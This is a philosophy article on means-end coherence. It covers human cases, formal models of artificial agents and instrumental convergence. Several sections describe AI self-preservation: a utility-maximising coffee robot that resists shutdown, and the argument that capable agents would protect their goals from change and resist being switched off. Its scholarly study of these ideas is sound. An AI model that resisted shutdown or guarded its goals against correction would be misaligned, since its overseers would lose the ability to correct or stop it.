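Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, proposes a link between ends and means that is looser than Lee's but still holds for each end separately. He holds that some attitudes are jointly incoherent if and only if it is part of their nature that anyone who has them is disposed to give up at least one when they are fully transparent to her. Attitudes are fully transparent to an agent when she knows and consciously believes that she has them, and isn't deceiving herself or compartmentalizing them. She need not think that they violate any requirement. Worsnip counts the lack of an intention as an attitude here, so one way to give it up is to form the intention.

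In Worsnip's example, you know that your friend's partner is cheating on her, and you intend to be the one who tells her. You believe you can do this only by calling her today. You might still not intend to call, perhaps because the call would be awkward and so you never think about your plan and what it requires at the same time. But suppose you announce that you definitely intend to tell her, that calling today is the only way, and that you do not intend to call. Worsnip thinks people would naturally take this as a joke. If you meant it, you would not really intend to tell her, although you might wish that you would or think it would be a good thing.

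Worsnip replies to Finlay that people do violate the instrumental principle when their attitudes aren't transparent to them. Worsnip's account also explains why there is no similar requirement on wishes, since a man can go on wishing he had a BMW while fully aware that he has this wish and isn't going to do anything about it.

Worsnip's account therefore avoids the first half of the dilemma. It only partly avoids the second, because it explains which combinations of attitudes are incoherent but not why anyone should avoid them. A disposition to revise one's attitudes isn't a reason to revise them. Worsnip accepts this and says he takes no firm stand on whether the requirements are normative.

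One might also worry that Worsnip is doing armchair psychology, since some people *say* that they are fully aware of an incoherence and content with it. Worsnip answers that any theory of intention will imply that some people misdescribe their own intentions, so their reports can't settle the matter. This is fair, but it makes the account hard to test. A depressed woman might say lucidly that she intends to visit her sister, that she must decide today to buy the ticket, and that she isn't going to. It seems harsh to tell her that she never intended to go. Worsnip could say that she is disposed to revise but that her depression is blocking the disposition, as a glass packed in foam is still fragile although it won't break. If so, we can't infer that an agent lacks the end from her failure to revise her attitudes.

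Other objections target the account as a general theory of coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Worsnip seems forced to deny either that clear-eyed akrasia is possible or that it is incoherent. Fink (2022), in *What (in)coherence is not*, argues that the account can't assess every combination of attitudes, and that it counts some agents as incoherent merely for having a single attitude. These objections could succeed even if Worsnip is right about ends and means.

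### A procrastinator, a self-deceiver and an agent without self-knowledge

Suppose the student keeps putting off studying. As long as she can reasonably trust herself to start tomorrow, she isn't incoherent. On the last evening she watches television and takes care not to think about the test. On Worsnip's account, she can still intend to pass, and she is incoherent. Now her flatmate reminds her that she must study tonight if she is going to pass. If she groans and fetches her books, or admits that she has given up, she did intend to pass before the reminder. But if she cheerfully agrees with everything her flatmate says, changes nothing, and isn't depressed or otherwise blocked, she only wished to pass.

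Self-deception is more complicated, because an agent can deceive himself about the means or about the end. Suppose a man says he is going to stop drinking, and falsely believes that he intends to go to a clinic on Monday. If, on seeing the truth, he would either form that intention or abandon his plan to stop drinking, he intends to stop and is deceived only about the means. If he would carry on exactly as before, he is also deceived about his end. He may also have ways of avoiding the truth. Worsnip describes Fabian, who believes that women find him extremely attractive. Whenever Fabian starts to reflect on how poor his evidence is, he goes for a drive with the stereo at full volume until he stops thinking about it.

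The hardest case for Worsnip is an agent that pursues things and has beliefs about what leads to what, but has no beliefs about its own attitudes, so they are never transparent to it. We could ask what it would do if it knew its own mind, but it would then be a very different creature, and the answer might tell us little about the original. We could also deny that it has intentions, but its lack of reflection seems a weak reason to do so. Lee's account is easier to apply here, because an attitude can be occurrent without the agent's being aware of it. We need only ask whether the creature adopts the means when it is using both its end and its belief about what the end requires.

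### Starting from action

Sergio Tenenbaum's extended theory of rationality, in his book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), starts from actions rather than intentions. It applies instrumental requirements to people who are *doing* something, such as baking a cake. Brunero discusses two of the theory's principles in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*. Under the first, someone who is pursuing an end is irrational if she knows that nothing she is doing about it will be sufficient. Under the second, someone who realizes that she can't achieve all her ends must abandon at least one. Tenenbaum thinks all other principles of instrumental rationality follow from his basic principles.

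The theory covers both necessary and sufficient means, but it doesn't require an agent to take every sufficient means. So the man who goes to Alaska by sea need not also intend to fly.

Most of the actions that interest Tenenbaum have gaps. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, a summary of part of the book, he describes someone who turns on the oven, whips the eggs, listens to the radio for a while, and then measures the flour. He is baking a cake the whole time, although listening to the radio does nothing to produce one. His end still limits what he may do in the gaps. For example, he can't go off to help a friend move house or listen to the radio all day. But there is no exact moment when he has to stop listening, because one more second never makes a difference. So he might be irrational over the whole afternoon without being irrational at any moment in it.

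The theory also implies that some procrastinators are rational. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, considers someone who puts off writing a book but then works faster and finishes an acceptable one on time. He thinks she was rational throughout with respect to writing the book, if she succeeded through her own competence and without damaging her other ends.

Tenenbaum treats an intention for the future as an action with a gap at the beginning. In an example from Paul's *Rational powers and inaction* (2023), someone who decides in winter to get in shape next summer is already pursuing that end. Paul points out that this view helps break down the distinction between having an end and acting on it.

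Brunero's first objection is that the theory leaves out people who have an end but haven't done anything about it. He imagines that he has decided to swim in a race tomorrow and believes that he must intend to register. Registration is about to close, but he doesn't intend to register, even though others have pointed this out and given him plenty of time to think. He is plainly irrational, but if he never takes any step towards the race, it is hard to find an action for Tenenbaum's principles to apply to. His failure to register isn't a gap in an action, because a gap needs something on either side of it. Brunero suggests that Tenenbaum could let the principles apply to future-directed intentions too.

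Tenenbaum replies that if the swimmer has turned down a party because of the race, he has already begun to pursue his end. If he has done nothing at all, Tenenbaum is somewhat inclined to call him incoherent but isn't sure that the fault is practical. It may only be a conflict among the beliefs that go with his intentions. Tenenbaum supports this with a climber who intends to reach the top of Everest and believes that she needs expensive equipment. She coherently buys the cheap kind, hoping that she is wrong. But the climber is relying on a small chance that the cheap equipment will be enough. Brunero's swimmer has no such chance to rely on, so her case doesn't show that he is coherent.

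The swimmer is also an awkward case for Worsnip, because the swimmer seems to know exactly which attitudes he has. Worsnip would have to say that the swimmer doesn't really intend to swim, that he hasn't properly taken in what people told him, or that something is stopping him from revising his attitudes.

Brunero's second objection concerns sufficient means. Patty chairs a philosophy department and wants the Dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the Dean would work, but she refuses on principle. Instead she lobbies a committee and writes a detailed request, which might not succeed. Patty knowingly fails to pursue the only means she knows to be sufficient, yet she is not irrational.

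Tenenbaum answers that Patty's end is really *trying* to get a hire, and that lobbying is sufficient for that. He compares her to a runner who could make sure of winning only by killing the other competitors, and who would naturally say that he is trying to win. Brunero objects that Patty's end is a hire, not an attempt to get one. Paul makes a similar point about someone trying to finish a marathon. Staying out all night beforehand may be compatible with trying, but a rational runner will go to bed because she wants to finish.

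Brunero adds a second Patty, who could get her hire by collecting a form from Mathematics Hall but has an intense phobia of the building. If unwillingness is enough to change Patty's end from hiring to trying, it also excuses the phobic Patty, who seems irrational. Tenenbaum says that whether she is irrational depends on the phobia. If going there would be so unpleasant that she has made avoiding the building one of her ends, he thinks no theory of rationality should condemn her. If she believes that she ought to go and doesn't, she is akratic, and he admits misgivings about how his theory handles akrasia. His treatment of the phobia is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection about the marathon, since someone who is really trying to do something holds herself to what success requires.

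### A goal that is never acted on

Suppose people say that a man's goal is to go to drama school, but he has never done anything about it. He believes he will get in only if he decides tonight to send the form, and he doesn't decide to. The table compares what the views imply in two cases. In the first, he has never connected the goal with this belief. In the second, he has connected them and nothing in him prevents a change of mind, but he is happy to leave things as they are.

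| View | He hasn't put the thoughts together | He has, and is happy to leave things as they are |
|---|---|---|
| Finlay | He doesn't have the goal | He doesn't have the goal |
| Lee | He may have the goal, but the requirement doesn't apply to him | He doesn't have the goal if he is using both thoughts |
| Worsnip | He has the goal if he is disposed to revise something on noticing, and he is incoherent | He has only a wish |
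| Tenenbaum | He is clearly pursuing the goal only if he has done or turned down something because of it | The same |
| Brunero | He can have the goal, and if so he is irrational | The same |

On Korsgaard's view, the verdict depends on whether the agent has committed himself to going. If he has, he is failing to do what he bound himself to do, though it is hard to say what his commitment consists in if he is content to let the deadline pass.

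We can't tell from his inaction alone which of these descriptions is right, but his other behavior would help. If he has refused a job abroad because he expects to be at drama school, Tenenbaum can say that he was already pursuing his goal. If someone hands him the form and he agrees that it must be sent tonight, then contentedly puts it in a drawer, on Worsnip's view he has only a wish, and he isn't means-end incoherent.

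## Intending the means in formal models of artificial agents

When a person neglects the means to something, it can be hard to tell whether they have it as an end or only wish for it. The designer of an artificial agent can settle this by definition, and computer scientists have done so in several ways. Some build agents that store intentions separately from beliefs and desires. Others define what it is for any machine to intend an outcome, regardless of its internal design. Still others give the agent a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and have it choose the action with the highest expected utility.

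These models differ over whether an agent can intend an end without intending a necessary means, and over whether it can drop the end. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that can be used to compare them, in which a robot fetches coffee. To do this, it has to acquire beans, operate an espresso machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first.

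### Plans and sub-goals

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are based on Bratman's view that intentions are attitudes in their own right. As Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe them, an agent's beliefs represent its information, its desires represent what motivates it, and its intentions represent what it has decided. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), by Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack, describes an early design. Their agent adopts partial plans. It must later work out how to carry out the steps it left open, and it normally ignores options that conflict with its plans. This saves an agent with limited resources from constantly reconsidering everything.

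In a typical implementation, a programmer gives the agent a library of plans. A robot's plan for fetching coffee might be to get beans, make an espresso and carry it to the office. When the robot reaches the first step, getting beans becomes a sub-goal, and the robot searches its library for a plan that achieves it, such as going to the shop. That plan may produce further sub-goals. If the shop is shut, the robot can try another plan, such as borrowing beans from next door. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) likewise teach their students that an agent with an intention should devote resources to achieving it and try again if its first plan fails.

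An agent that acts from a library of plans intends a means because one of its plans includes that step, not because it believes the step is necessary. Suppose a programmer writes a coffee plan that leaves out getting the beans. The robot might believe that it will fetch coffee only if it now intends to get beans, and still start the empty machine. It would then be means-end incoherent. More often, the library has no plan that works for some step, so the step fails, the larger plan fails with it, and the robot drops its end. This satisfies the wide-scope principle, although the robot never considered whether the coffee was worth the trouble.

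### Side effects and necessary means

Logicians have tried to state what all belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents have in common. One aim is to avoid implying that an agent intends every side effect it foresees. A robot may know that its grinder will wake the neighbours without intending to wake them. Cohen and Levesque designed the logic in *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990) partly to allow for such cases.

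Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, offer a different solution. They represent each possible world as a tree, with a single past and a branch for each way things could still go. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and intends whatever is true in all its intention worlds. For each world the agent considers possible, the intention worlds must include a pruned copy, with only the branches the agent has chosen to pursue. But they may also include worlds that the agent *doesn't* consider possible. In one of these, the robot might grind the beans while the neighbours sleep on. Because the neighbours don't wake in that world, the robot doesn't intend to wake them, even if it is certain that it will. (Rao and Georgeff's own example is the pain of having a tooth filled.) They object that in Cohen and Levesque's logic,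 an agent can avoid intending a side effect only if it might later stop believing that the side effect will follow.

The difficulty is that the same device works for necessary means. Rao and Georgeff prove that an agent can intend one thing, believe that it will inevitably always bring another with it, and not intend the other. If we again write I for "intends" and B for "believes", the following is consistent:

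I(E) ∧ B(inevitably always (E → M)) ∧ ¬I(M)

Here M could be waking the neighbours or acquiring the beans, because the arrow covers both what fetching coffee causes and what it requires. Rao and Georgeff make no exception for means, so their robot can intend to fetch coffee and be sure that this requires beans without intending to acquire any.

This still isn't means-end incoherence, which also requires the robot to believe that it will fetch the coffee only if it now *intends* to acquire beans. If we give the robot that belief, the logic has a surprising consequence:

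1. The robot intends to fetch coffee.
2. It believes that it will fetch coffee only if it now intends to acquire beans.
3. In this logic, an agent intends an end only if every world it considers possible has some branch on which it achieves the end.
4. So in every world the robot considers possible, it now intends to acquire beans.
5. So the robot believes that it intends to acquire beans.

The robot may be wrong about this. Rao and Georgeff's basic axioms imply that an agent that intends something believes that it does, but not that an agent that believes it intends something actually does. So a robot can apparently be means-end incoherent, provided that it is mistaken about its own intentions. Setiya's attempt to explain means-end coherence as coherence of belief had the same gap. Rao and Georgeff also mention a stronger version of the axioms, on which an agent intends something if and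 only if it believes that it does. On that version, line 5 implies that the robot intends to acquire beans, so means-end incoherence is impossible.

The stronger logic is neutral between the wide-scope and narrow-scope principles because it has no operator for what rationality requires. It implies that if an agent has the end and the belief, it intends the means. An engineer could treat this conditional as a specification and reject any robot that doesn't satisfy it. That would be a wide-scope requirement, since a robot without the end would also satisfy the conditional.

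### When an agent may drop its end

Rao and Georgeff describe three commitment strategies, which differ in how long an agent keeps an intention:

- *Blind commitment*: the agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved the end.
- *Single-minded commitment*: the agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved the end, or no longer believes that the end is possible.
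- *Open-minded commitment*: the agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved the end, or no longer has the end as a goal.

With U for "until", the axiom for single-minded commitment is roughly this:

I(E) → inevitably [I(E) U (B(E has happened) ∨ ¬B(E is still possible))]

The strategies don't mention means, but they affect how an agent can escape incoherence. The ruler discussed earlier believes that he will stay in power only if he intends to kill his rival. If he is blindly committed to staying in power, he can't abdicate, and wide-scopers face the objection about unalterable ends. If he is single-minded, he can't abdicate either, as long as he thinks he could keep power by murder. His horror of murder is irrelevant, because it doesn't make staying in power impossible. So if he keeps his belief about the means, he can be coherent only by intending the killing, which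 is what the narrow-scope principle requires. An open-minded ruler can abdicate if power stops being one of his goals, although Rao and Georgeff don't specify when a goal may change.

Blind commitment also has odd effects on belief. In this logic an agent can intend only what it believes possible, so a blindly committed robot must go on believing that it can fetch the coffee until it believes it has done so. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and they infer that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. If someone has destroyed every coffee bean in the world, the robot will eventually believe falsely that it has fetched the coffee. Rao and Georgeff show that an agent whose beliefs are all true will succeed, but this only means that no such agent could be blindly committed to fetching coffee in a world without beans.

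Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that these results hold whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions, so they prove a more useful result for single-minded agents. If such an agent performs only intentional actions and keeps believing, as it acts, that the end is within reach, it will come to believe that it has succeeded. The agent can work this out for itself, and it can also see that it may fail if it stops acting on its intentions. Rao and Georgeff think this avoids Drew McDermott's "Little Nell" problem, in which an agent plans a rescue, concludes that the plan will work, and then drops it because the victim is going to be safe.

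One case of particular interest is an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Such a robot could lose interest in coffee on the way to the shop and still insist on buying the beans. The wide-scope principle doesn't forbid this, but the robot has clearly gone wrong. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends.

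Singh's main target is Cohen and Levesque, whose agents keep an intention until they believe that they have satisfied it or never will. He gives the example of Joe, who intends to go to Mars but gives up when he realizes that he doesn't want to go through the training. Joe still thinks he could get to Mars, so their rule doesn't let him give up. They also allow an agent to drop an intention when the reason for it no longer holds. But Joe wanted to be remembered as a pioneer of space travel, and he may still want that. (Singh found other faults as well. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, report that he showed the theory to be inconsistent in places, and they try to repair it.)

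Philosophers usually allow Joe more freedom. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons*, holds that people must act on an intention unless they deliberately repudiate it, but that they can repudiate it without a reason. On this view Joe can change his mind, and he is at fault only if he still intends to go to Mars but ignores the training. Blind and single-minded commitment don't allow him to drop the intention this way, so they require more persistence than the wide-scope and narrow-scope principles, neither of which requires him to keep intending to go.

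### Legal definitions of machine intent

Courts may need to know what a program intended even if its programmer never gave it a component called an intention. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton 2021) derives definitions for this purpose from criminal law, mostly English and American. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action could cause it, and aims at it. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to hit his target.

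Ashton also wants any definition to satisfy *means-end consistency*. Under this condition, an agent that directly intends a final result also directly intends any intermediate results it must bring about first. In 1960, an English court similarly found that a man who had bribed a mayor intended to corrupt a public official, although he did it only as a means of exposing corruption.

An agent indirectly or "obliquely" intends a side effect if it is almost certain that the side effect will follow from its action or from the result it is aiming at. Suppose a man puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He directly intends the payout, and also the explosion, because there will be no payout without it. The passengers' deaths are not a means to the payout, and they aren't almost certain when he plants the bomb, since it may not go off. But they are almost certain if it does,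 so he obliquely intends them. A robot that knows its grinder will wake the neighbours also obliquely intends to wake them. The BDI logicians tried to exclude such side effects from what an agent intends, but Ashton counts them as intended in a weaker sense.

One part of the definition of direct intent seems too broad. Ashton counts an agent as implicitly aiming at a result if it foresees that some alternative action would be less likely to cause that result. The bomber could have stayed at home, which would have been much less likely to kill anyone. So he seems to intend the deaths directly after all, and the distinction between means and side effects disappears. Ashton defends the clause on the ground that courts can't observe a defendant's aims and have to infer them from actions. But this makes implicit aim better as evidence of intent than as part of its definition.

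On Ashton's account, a robot can't directly intend to fetch coffee through a series of actions without also intending the necessary results of those actions. If the series includes buying beans, and the coffee requires them, the robot intends to have the beans. A robot that does nothing doesn't intend to fetch coffee, because Ashton thinks that intending a result requires acting. For example, nobody intends to win the lottery before buying a ticket. Ashton's separate definition for future actions requires the agent to be committed to performing them. The student who won't study believes that nothing she is committed to doing will get her through the test, so on this definition she doesn't intend to pass.

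Means-end consistency is therefore not a rule that an agent could break. The man who bribed the mayor broke a law against corrupting officials, but the court uses means-end consistency only to decide which results of his actions count as intended.

### The robot that resists being switched off

Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of what an agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed anyway. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been certain to cause the outcome.

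Suppose the robot gains 10 units of utility from coffee and loses 4 by resisting being switched off. Someone will switch it off unless it resists, and nothing else it does lowers its utility.

| What the robot does | Utility as things are | Utility if it were certain to stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Resists and fetches the coffee | 6 | 6 |
| Tries to fetch the coffee without resisting | 0 | 10 |

As things are, the robot does better by resisting. If it were certain to stay on anyway, not resisting would be at least as good, since it would get the coffee and save the 4. The robot therefore resists in order to stay on, so Ward and colleagues count staying on as intended. It need not value staying on for its own sake, because its utility depends only on coffee and costs. Waking the neighbours is a side effect, because even if they were certain to wake up anyway, a robot that didn't resist would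 still get nothing.

The full definition requires the following, where π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is an alternative, and Y is a set of outcomes:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as it would be under π

The definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough, which allows for outcomes that matter only in combination. Suppose the alternative is to stand still, and that the coffee will appear if the robot stays on, the beans are in the machine and the machine runs. Fixing just one or two of these outcomes wouldn't make standing still as good as fetching the coffee, but fixing all three would, so the robot intends all three. The definition also limits Y to particular circumstances, because an agent may intend an outcome only in some of them.

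An agent doesn't intend every necessary condition of its end. The robot needs the building to have electricity, but it doesn't intend this if the power will be on whatever the robot does.

The robot also cannot intend to fetch coffee while neglecting a necessary means. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, according to its own model of the world, its decision actually causes that outcome. If the robot doesn't resist, and its model implies that someone will then switch it off, its decision doesn't cause coffee to arrive. So it doesn't count as intentionally fetching coffee. The result is like Finlay's view that means-end incoherence is impossible, but it follows from the definition and needs no argument about human psychology. The definition also helps rule out incoherence by covering only a single choice of policy, so the robot never reaches a later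 moment at which it could neglect the means or drop the end.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, which an observer can apply without knowing the agent's utility function. An agent intends an outcome, on this version, if it changes its behaviour when the outcome is already guaranteed. They apply it to a program trained to play the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program's character, the character carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that the program never intended to get the coin. Someone who assumed that getting the coin was its end might accuse it of ignoring an easy means.

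They also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it first needed to get the user to say "monkey", and once the user had done so, it moved on to hinting at bananas. This fits the definition, since GPT-4 stopped pursuing the intermediate step once it had achieved it. But the prompt had told GPT-4 the necessary means, and the demonstration was a single conversation.

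Another of their examples shows how hard it is to infer ends from behaviour. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it had no such intention. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, teaching him may have been intentional.

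### Valuing an outcome and intending it

The robot in the table resists because 10 − 4 = 6, which is more than 0. If resisting reduced its utility by 12 instead, fetching the coffee would give it 10 − 12 = −2. An expected-utility maximiser would then let someone switch it off and would not fetch the coffee.

This robot is not means-end incoherent, even though it doesn't resist and believes that resisting is necessary for something it values. It values the coffee without intending to fetch it, like the man who wants a BMW but not the job that would pay for one. A utility function also usually assigns value to outcomes that the agent can't have together. If the robot has one cup, and values coffee at 10 and tea at 8, it can make the coffee and do nothing about the tea without being incoherent.

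The robot hasn't changed its goals either. Its utility function assigns 10 to coffee whether resisting lowers utility by 4 or by 12, but the best action changes. So even if nobody can alter the utility function, the robot doesn't have to bring about everything it values.

A fixed intention works more like a constraint. Suppose we program another robot to deliver the coffee at the lowest possible cost, however high that is. It will resist whether resisting costs 12 or 1,200, as long as it can still deliver the coffee. A maximiser that valued coffee at a million would behave the same way, but only while the cost stayed below a million.

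Whether a maximiser takes a necessary means also depends on how likely that means is to work. Suppose coffee is worth 10 and resisting lowers utility by 4. If resisting has only a 30 per cent chance of keeping the robot on, its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so a maximiser won't resist. The chance has to be above 40 per cent.

The table compares a maximiser with Rao and Georgeff's agents in four situations, assuming that each agent initially aims to fetch coffee.

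| Situation | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting costs 4 | Keeps the end | Keeps the end | Keeps the end while it is a goal | Fetches the coffee |
| Resisting costs 12 | Keeps the end | Keeps the end | Keeps the end while it is a goal | Goes without |
| There are no beans left anywhere | Keeps the end and goes on thinking it possible | Drops the end on realizing this | Drops the end on realizing this | Goes without |
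| Nobody wants coffee any more | Keeps the end | Keeps the end while it seems possible | Can drop the end | Goes without, if its utility depends on someone wanting it |

A maximiser can look committed when it is only weighing the remaining costs against the benefit. Suppose a robot has spent 4 on beans for a coffee worth 10 before it learns that it will have to resist, and that resisting will cost 7. The total cost will be 11, which is more than the coffee is worth. But the 4 is already spent, so the robot compares a gain of 10 − 7 = 3 from continuing with 0 from stopping, and carries on. If resisting costs 12, it stops and wastes the beans.

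A maximiser can still be irrational by its own standard. If resisting costs 4 and the robot does nothing, it gives up 6 units of utility for no reason. But this is a failure to choose the best action, not a failure to pursue an end it has adopted. The rule of maximizing expected utility tells the robot what to choose given its utilities and beliefs, without first asking which outcomes it intends. (It is a further question whether an agent that can alter its own utility function could comply by changing what it values.)

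Singh thinks this makes it hard to find any use for intentions. We could help Joe by letting agents drop an end when it is no longer worth what it takes to achieve, as well as when it has become impossible. But then an agent should keep an intention exactly as long as the intention has positive expected utility. If the agent has to check this at every moment, it can just choose the best action each time, and its intentions make no difference.

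Singh answers that limited agents don't have the resources to check at every moment. Someone committed to being at the airport at six doesn't spend the afternoon wondering whether to go to a café instead. If no taxi comes, she walks to a better spot, rents a car or asks a friend for a lift, but she shouldn't hijack a bus. Singh proposes that an agent set its degree of commitment by the utility it expects, and reconsider only when it has put in well over that much effort or has run out of options that are easy and safe enough. A robot that expects a utility of 10 from the coffee would therefore not recalculate whenever the price of beans went up.

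A robot that keeps its end between one deliberation and the next can be means-end incoherent in a way that an ideal maximiser can't. During that time, it may fail to form an intention that it believes the end requires.

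## Whether a rational artificial agent may abandon its goal

The designers of the coffee robot decided when it could drop its goal. A more capable agent might be able to rewrite its own program and give itself a different goal. Many writers on AI risk expect such an agent to keep its goal and stop others from changing it, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later.

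Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he started from microeconomics and concluded that any efficient goal-directed system, whatever its main goal, would tend to improve its own efficiency, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and resist shutdown. Nobody would have to program these tendencies in. Omohundro called them "drives", meaning only that a system will have them unless someone counteracts them.

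In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some means would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Goal preservation is one of these means. An agent that keeps its present goal will probably work towards it in the future, which gives the agent a reason now to prevent changes to that goal. Bostrom applies this only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. A robot whose final goal is to get coffee has no reason to protect its intention to visit a shop that turns out to be shut.

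Bostrom also describes four situations in which an agent might change a terminal goal on purpose:

- Others won't make deals with the agent unless they can see that keeping its word is one of its terminal goals.
- Others care what its goals are, and it has a reason to satisfy or frustrate their preferences.
- It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its utility function costs more to store than that part is likely to be worth.

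In all four of Bostrom's exceptions, the change of goal serves something the agent already wants. The exceptions therefore rest on the same reasoning as his rule, that an agent will judge a change of goal by the goals it has at the time.

### The timing problem

Southan, Helena Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is a matter of taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is a matter of choosing one's ends for reasons. Their argument concerns means-rationality, and one can set it out like this:

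1. An agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a required means to a goal that it has.
2. Until it abandons a goal, an agent can take every means that the goal requires.
3. Once it has abandoned the goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't required to take any means to it.
4. So an agent can abandon a goal without violating means-rationality.

Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She has failed by the standard of her old goal, but she no longer has that goal.

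Southan and her co-authors deny only that an agent makes an instrumental mistake by giving up a goal. Their conclusion is consistent with the fact that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

The wide-scope principle suits this argument because it counts giving up the end as one way to comply. But a narrow-scoper can accept the argument too. On the narrow-scope principle, Ronya must take the means only while she has the end, and if people can exit such a requirement without violating it, she does so on Monday night.

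Ronya may have had good reason to keep her goal of healthy teeth, but that is a point about ends-rationality, and defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis can't easily use it. They usually also accept what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is an artificial agent whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If the agent stops counting, it need not be ignoring any good reason to count. It may also have no well-being to lose, so stopping need not make its life worse, as giving up a friendship might for a person.

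### Marian and the button

The argument is harder to accept when an agent can foresee losing its goal. Suppose Marian intends to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a certain button by noon on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she has no interest in the wall and goes for a walk.

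The timing argument implies that Marian is never irrational. On the first day she has the goal and is painting, and on the second day she isn't painting but no longer has the goal. The obvious reply is that she was irrational at noon on the first day, because she still had the goal and didn't press the button, which was necessary for achieving it.

The success of this reply depends on whether Marian dropped her goal at noon or kept it then and let it lapse overnight. The table gives her attitudes in each case, assuming that at nine o'clock she reasonably thinks she can leave the decision until noon.

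| Time and version | Intends to paint the wall | Believes she will only if she now intends to press | Intends to press | Narrow-scope | Wide-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine o'clock, every version | Yes | No | No | Does not apply | Satisfied |
| Noon, she decides to press | Yes | Yes | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Noon, she keeps the goal and lets it lapse | Yes | Yes | No | Violated | Violated |
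| Noon, she drops the goal | No | Yes | No | Does not apply | Satisfied |
| Day two, after a lapse or a drop | No | Makes no difference | No | Does not apply | Satisfied |

If Marian lets the goal lapse, she is means-end incoherent at noon on both principles. Pressing is a means like any other, even though it works by preserving one of her attitudes. Setting an alarm to remind oneself to finish a job works the same way, and someone who intends to finish and knows he will forget without the alarm is incoherent if he doesn't intend to set it.

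Southan and colleagues call an objection of this kind the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality by making sure now that it will later lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. Marian has set herself up to fail, but by the time she fails to paint the wall, painting it isn't her goal. So she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time.

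This answer confuses failing to achieve a goal with being means-end incoherent. A student who studies hard and then misses the test through illness has failed, but her attitudes were coherent. The student who won't study is incoherent even if the teacher later decides to pass everyone. We can judge whether each student is coherent before we know the outcome. The same is true of Marian at noon, so it doesn't matter whose goal the wall is on the second day.

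The exception is also hard to limit. Suppose Marian will die overnight unless she takes some medicine. If she dies, she also won't have the goal of painting the wall when the second day comes, so she will never fail to achieve a goal she has at the time. It would follow that her goal gives her no need to take the medicine. Southan and her co-authors could answer that staying alive is different from keeping a goal, so their exception doesn't cover it. But their reason for the exception seems to apply equally well to staying alive, and hardly anyone would say that a woman who intends to finish a wall tomorrow can coherently make no effort to be alive tomorrow.

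A better defence of Marian depends on what her goal was. People often intend to do something only if they still want to when the time comes, as they usually do when they plan to go dancing. If Marian intended to paint the wall only as long as she still cared about it, losing interest wouldn't defeat her intention, and pressing the button wasn't a necessary means to fulfilling it. But if she intended the wall to be blue by the second evening whether or not she still cared, pressing the button was necessary.

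Some critics think that a goal that doesn't incline the agent to achieve it isn't really a goal. If I tell my boss that finishing the report is my goal, but I'm content to lose all interest in it tonight, he may reasonably doubt me. Korsgaard's account of willing an end suggests something similar, since she thinks that a person who will pursue an end only until she feels like doing something else hasn't committed herself to it. On a view like this, if Marian calmly watches noon pass, she may never have intended to finish the wall. She would then be coherent, but her case wouldn't help the timing argument, because she wouldn't be an example of someone who has a goal and lets it go.

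### Dropping a goal and arranging to lose it

If Marian drops the goal at noon, the table has no violation at any time. A critic could object that she decides to drop the goal while she still has it, and that keeping the goal is also a necessary means to painting the wall. But people ordinarily keep their ends without having to intend to, as Broome's traveller wakes at six without trying because of the donkey. If Marian does come to think that she will keep the goal only if she now intends to, she can still be coherent by giving it up at once.

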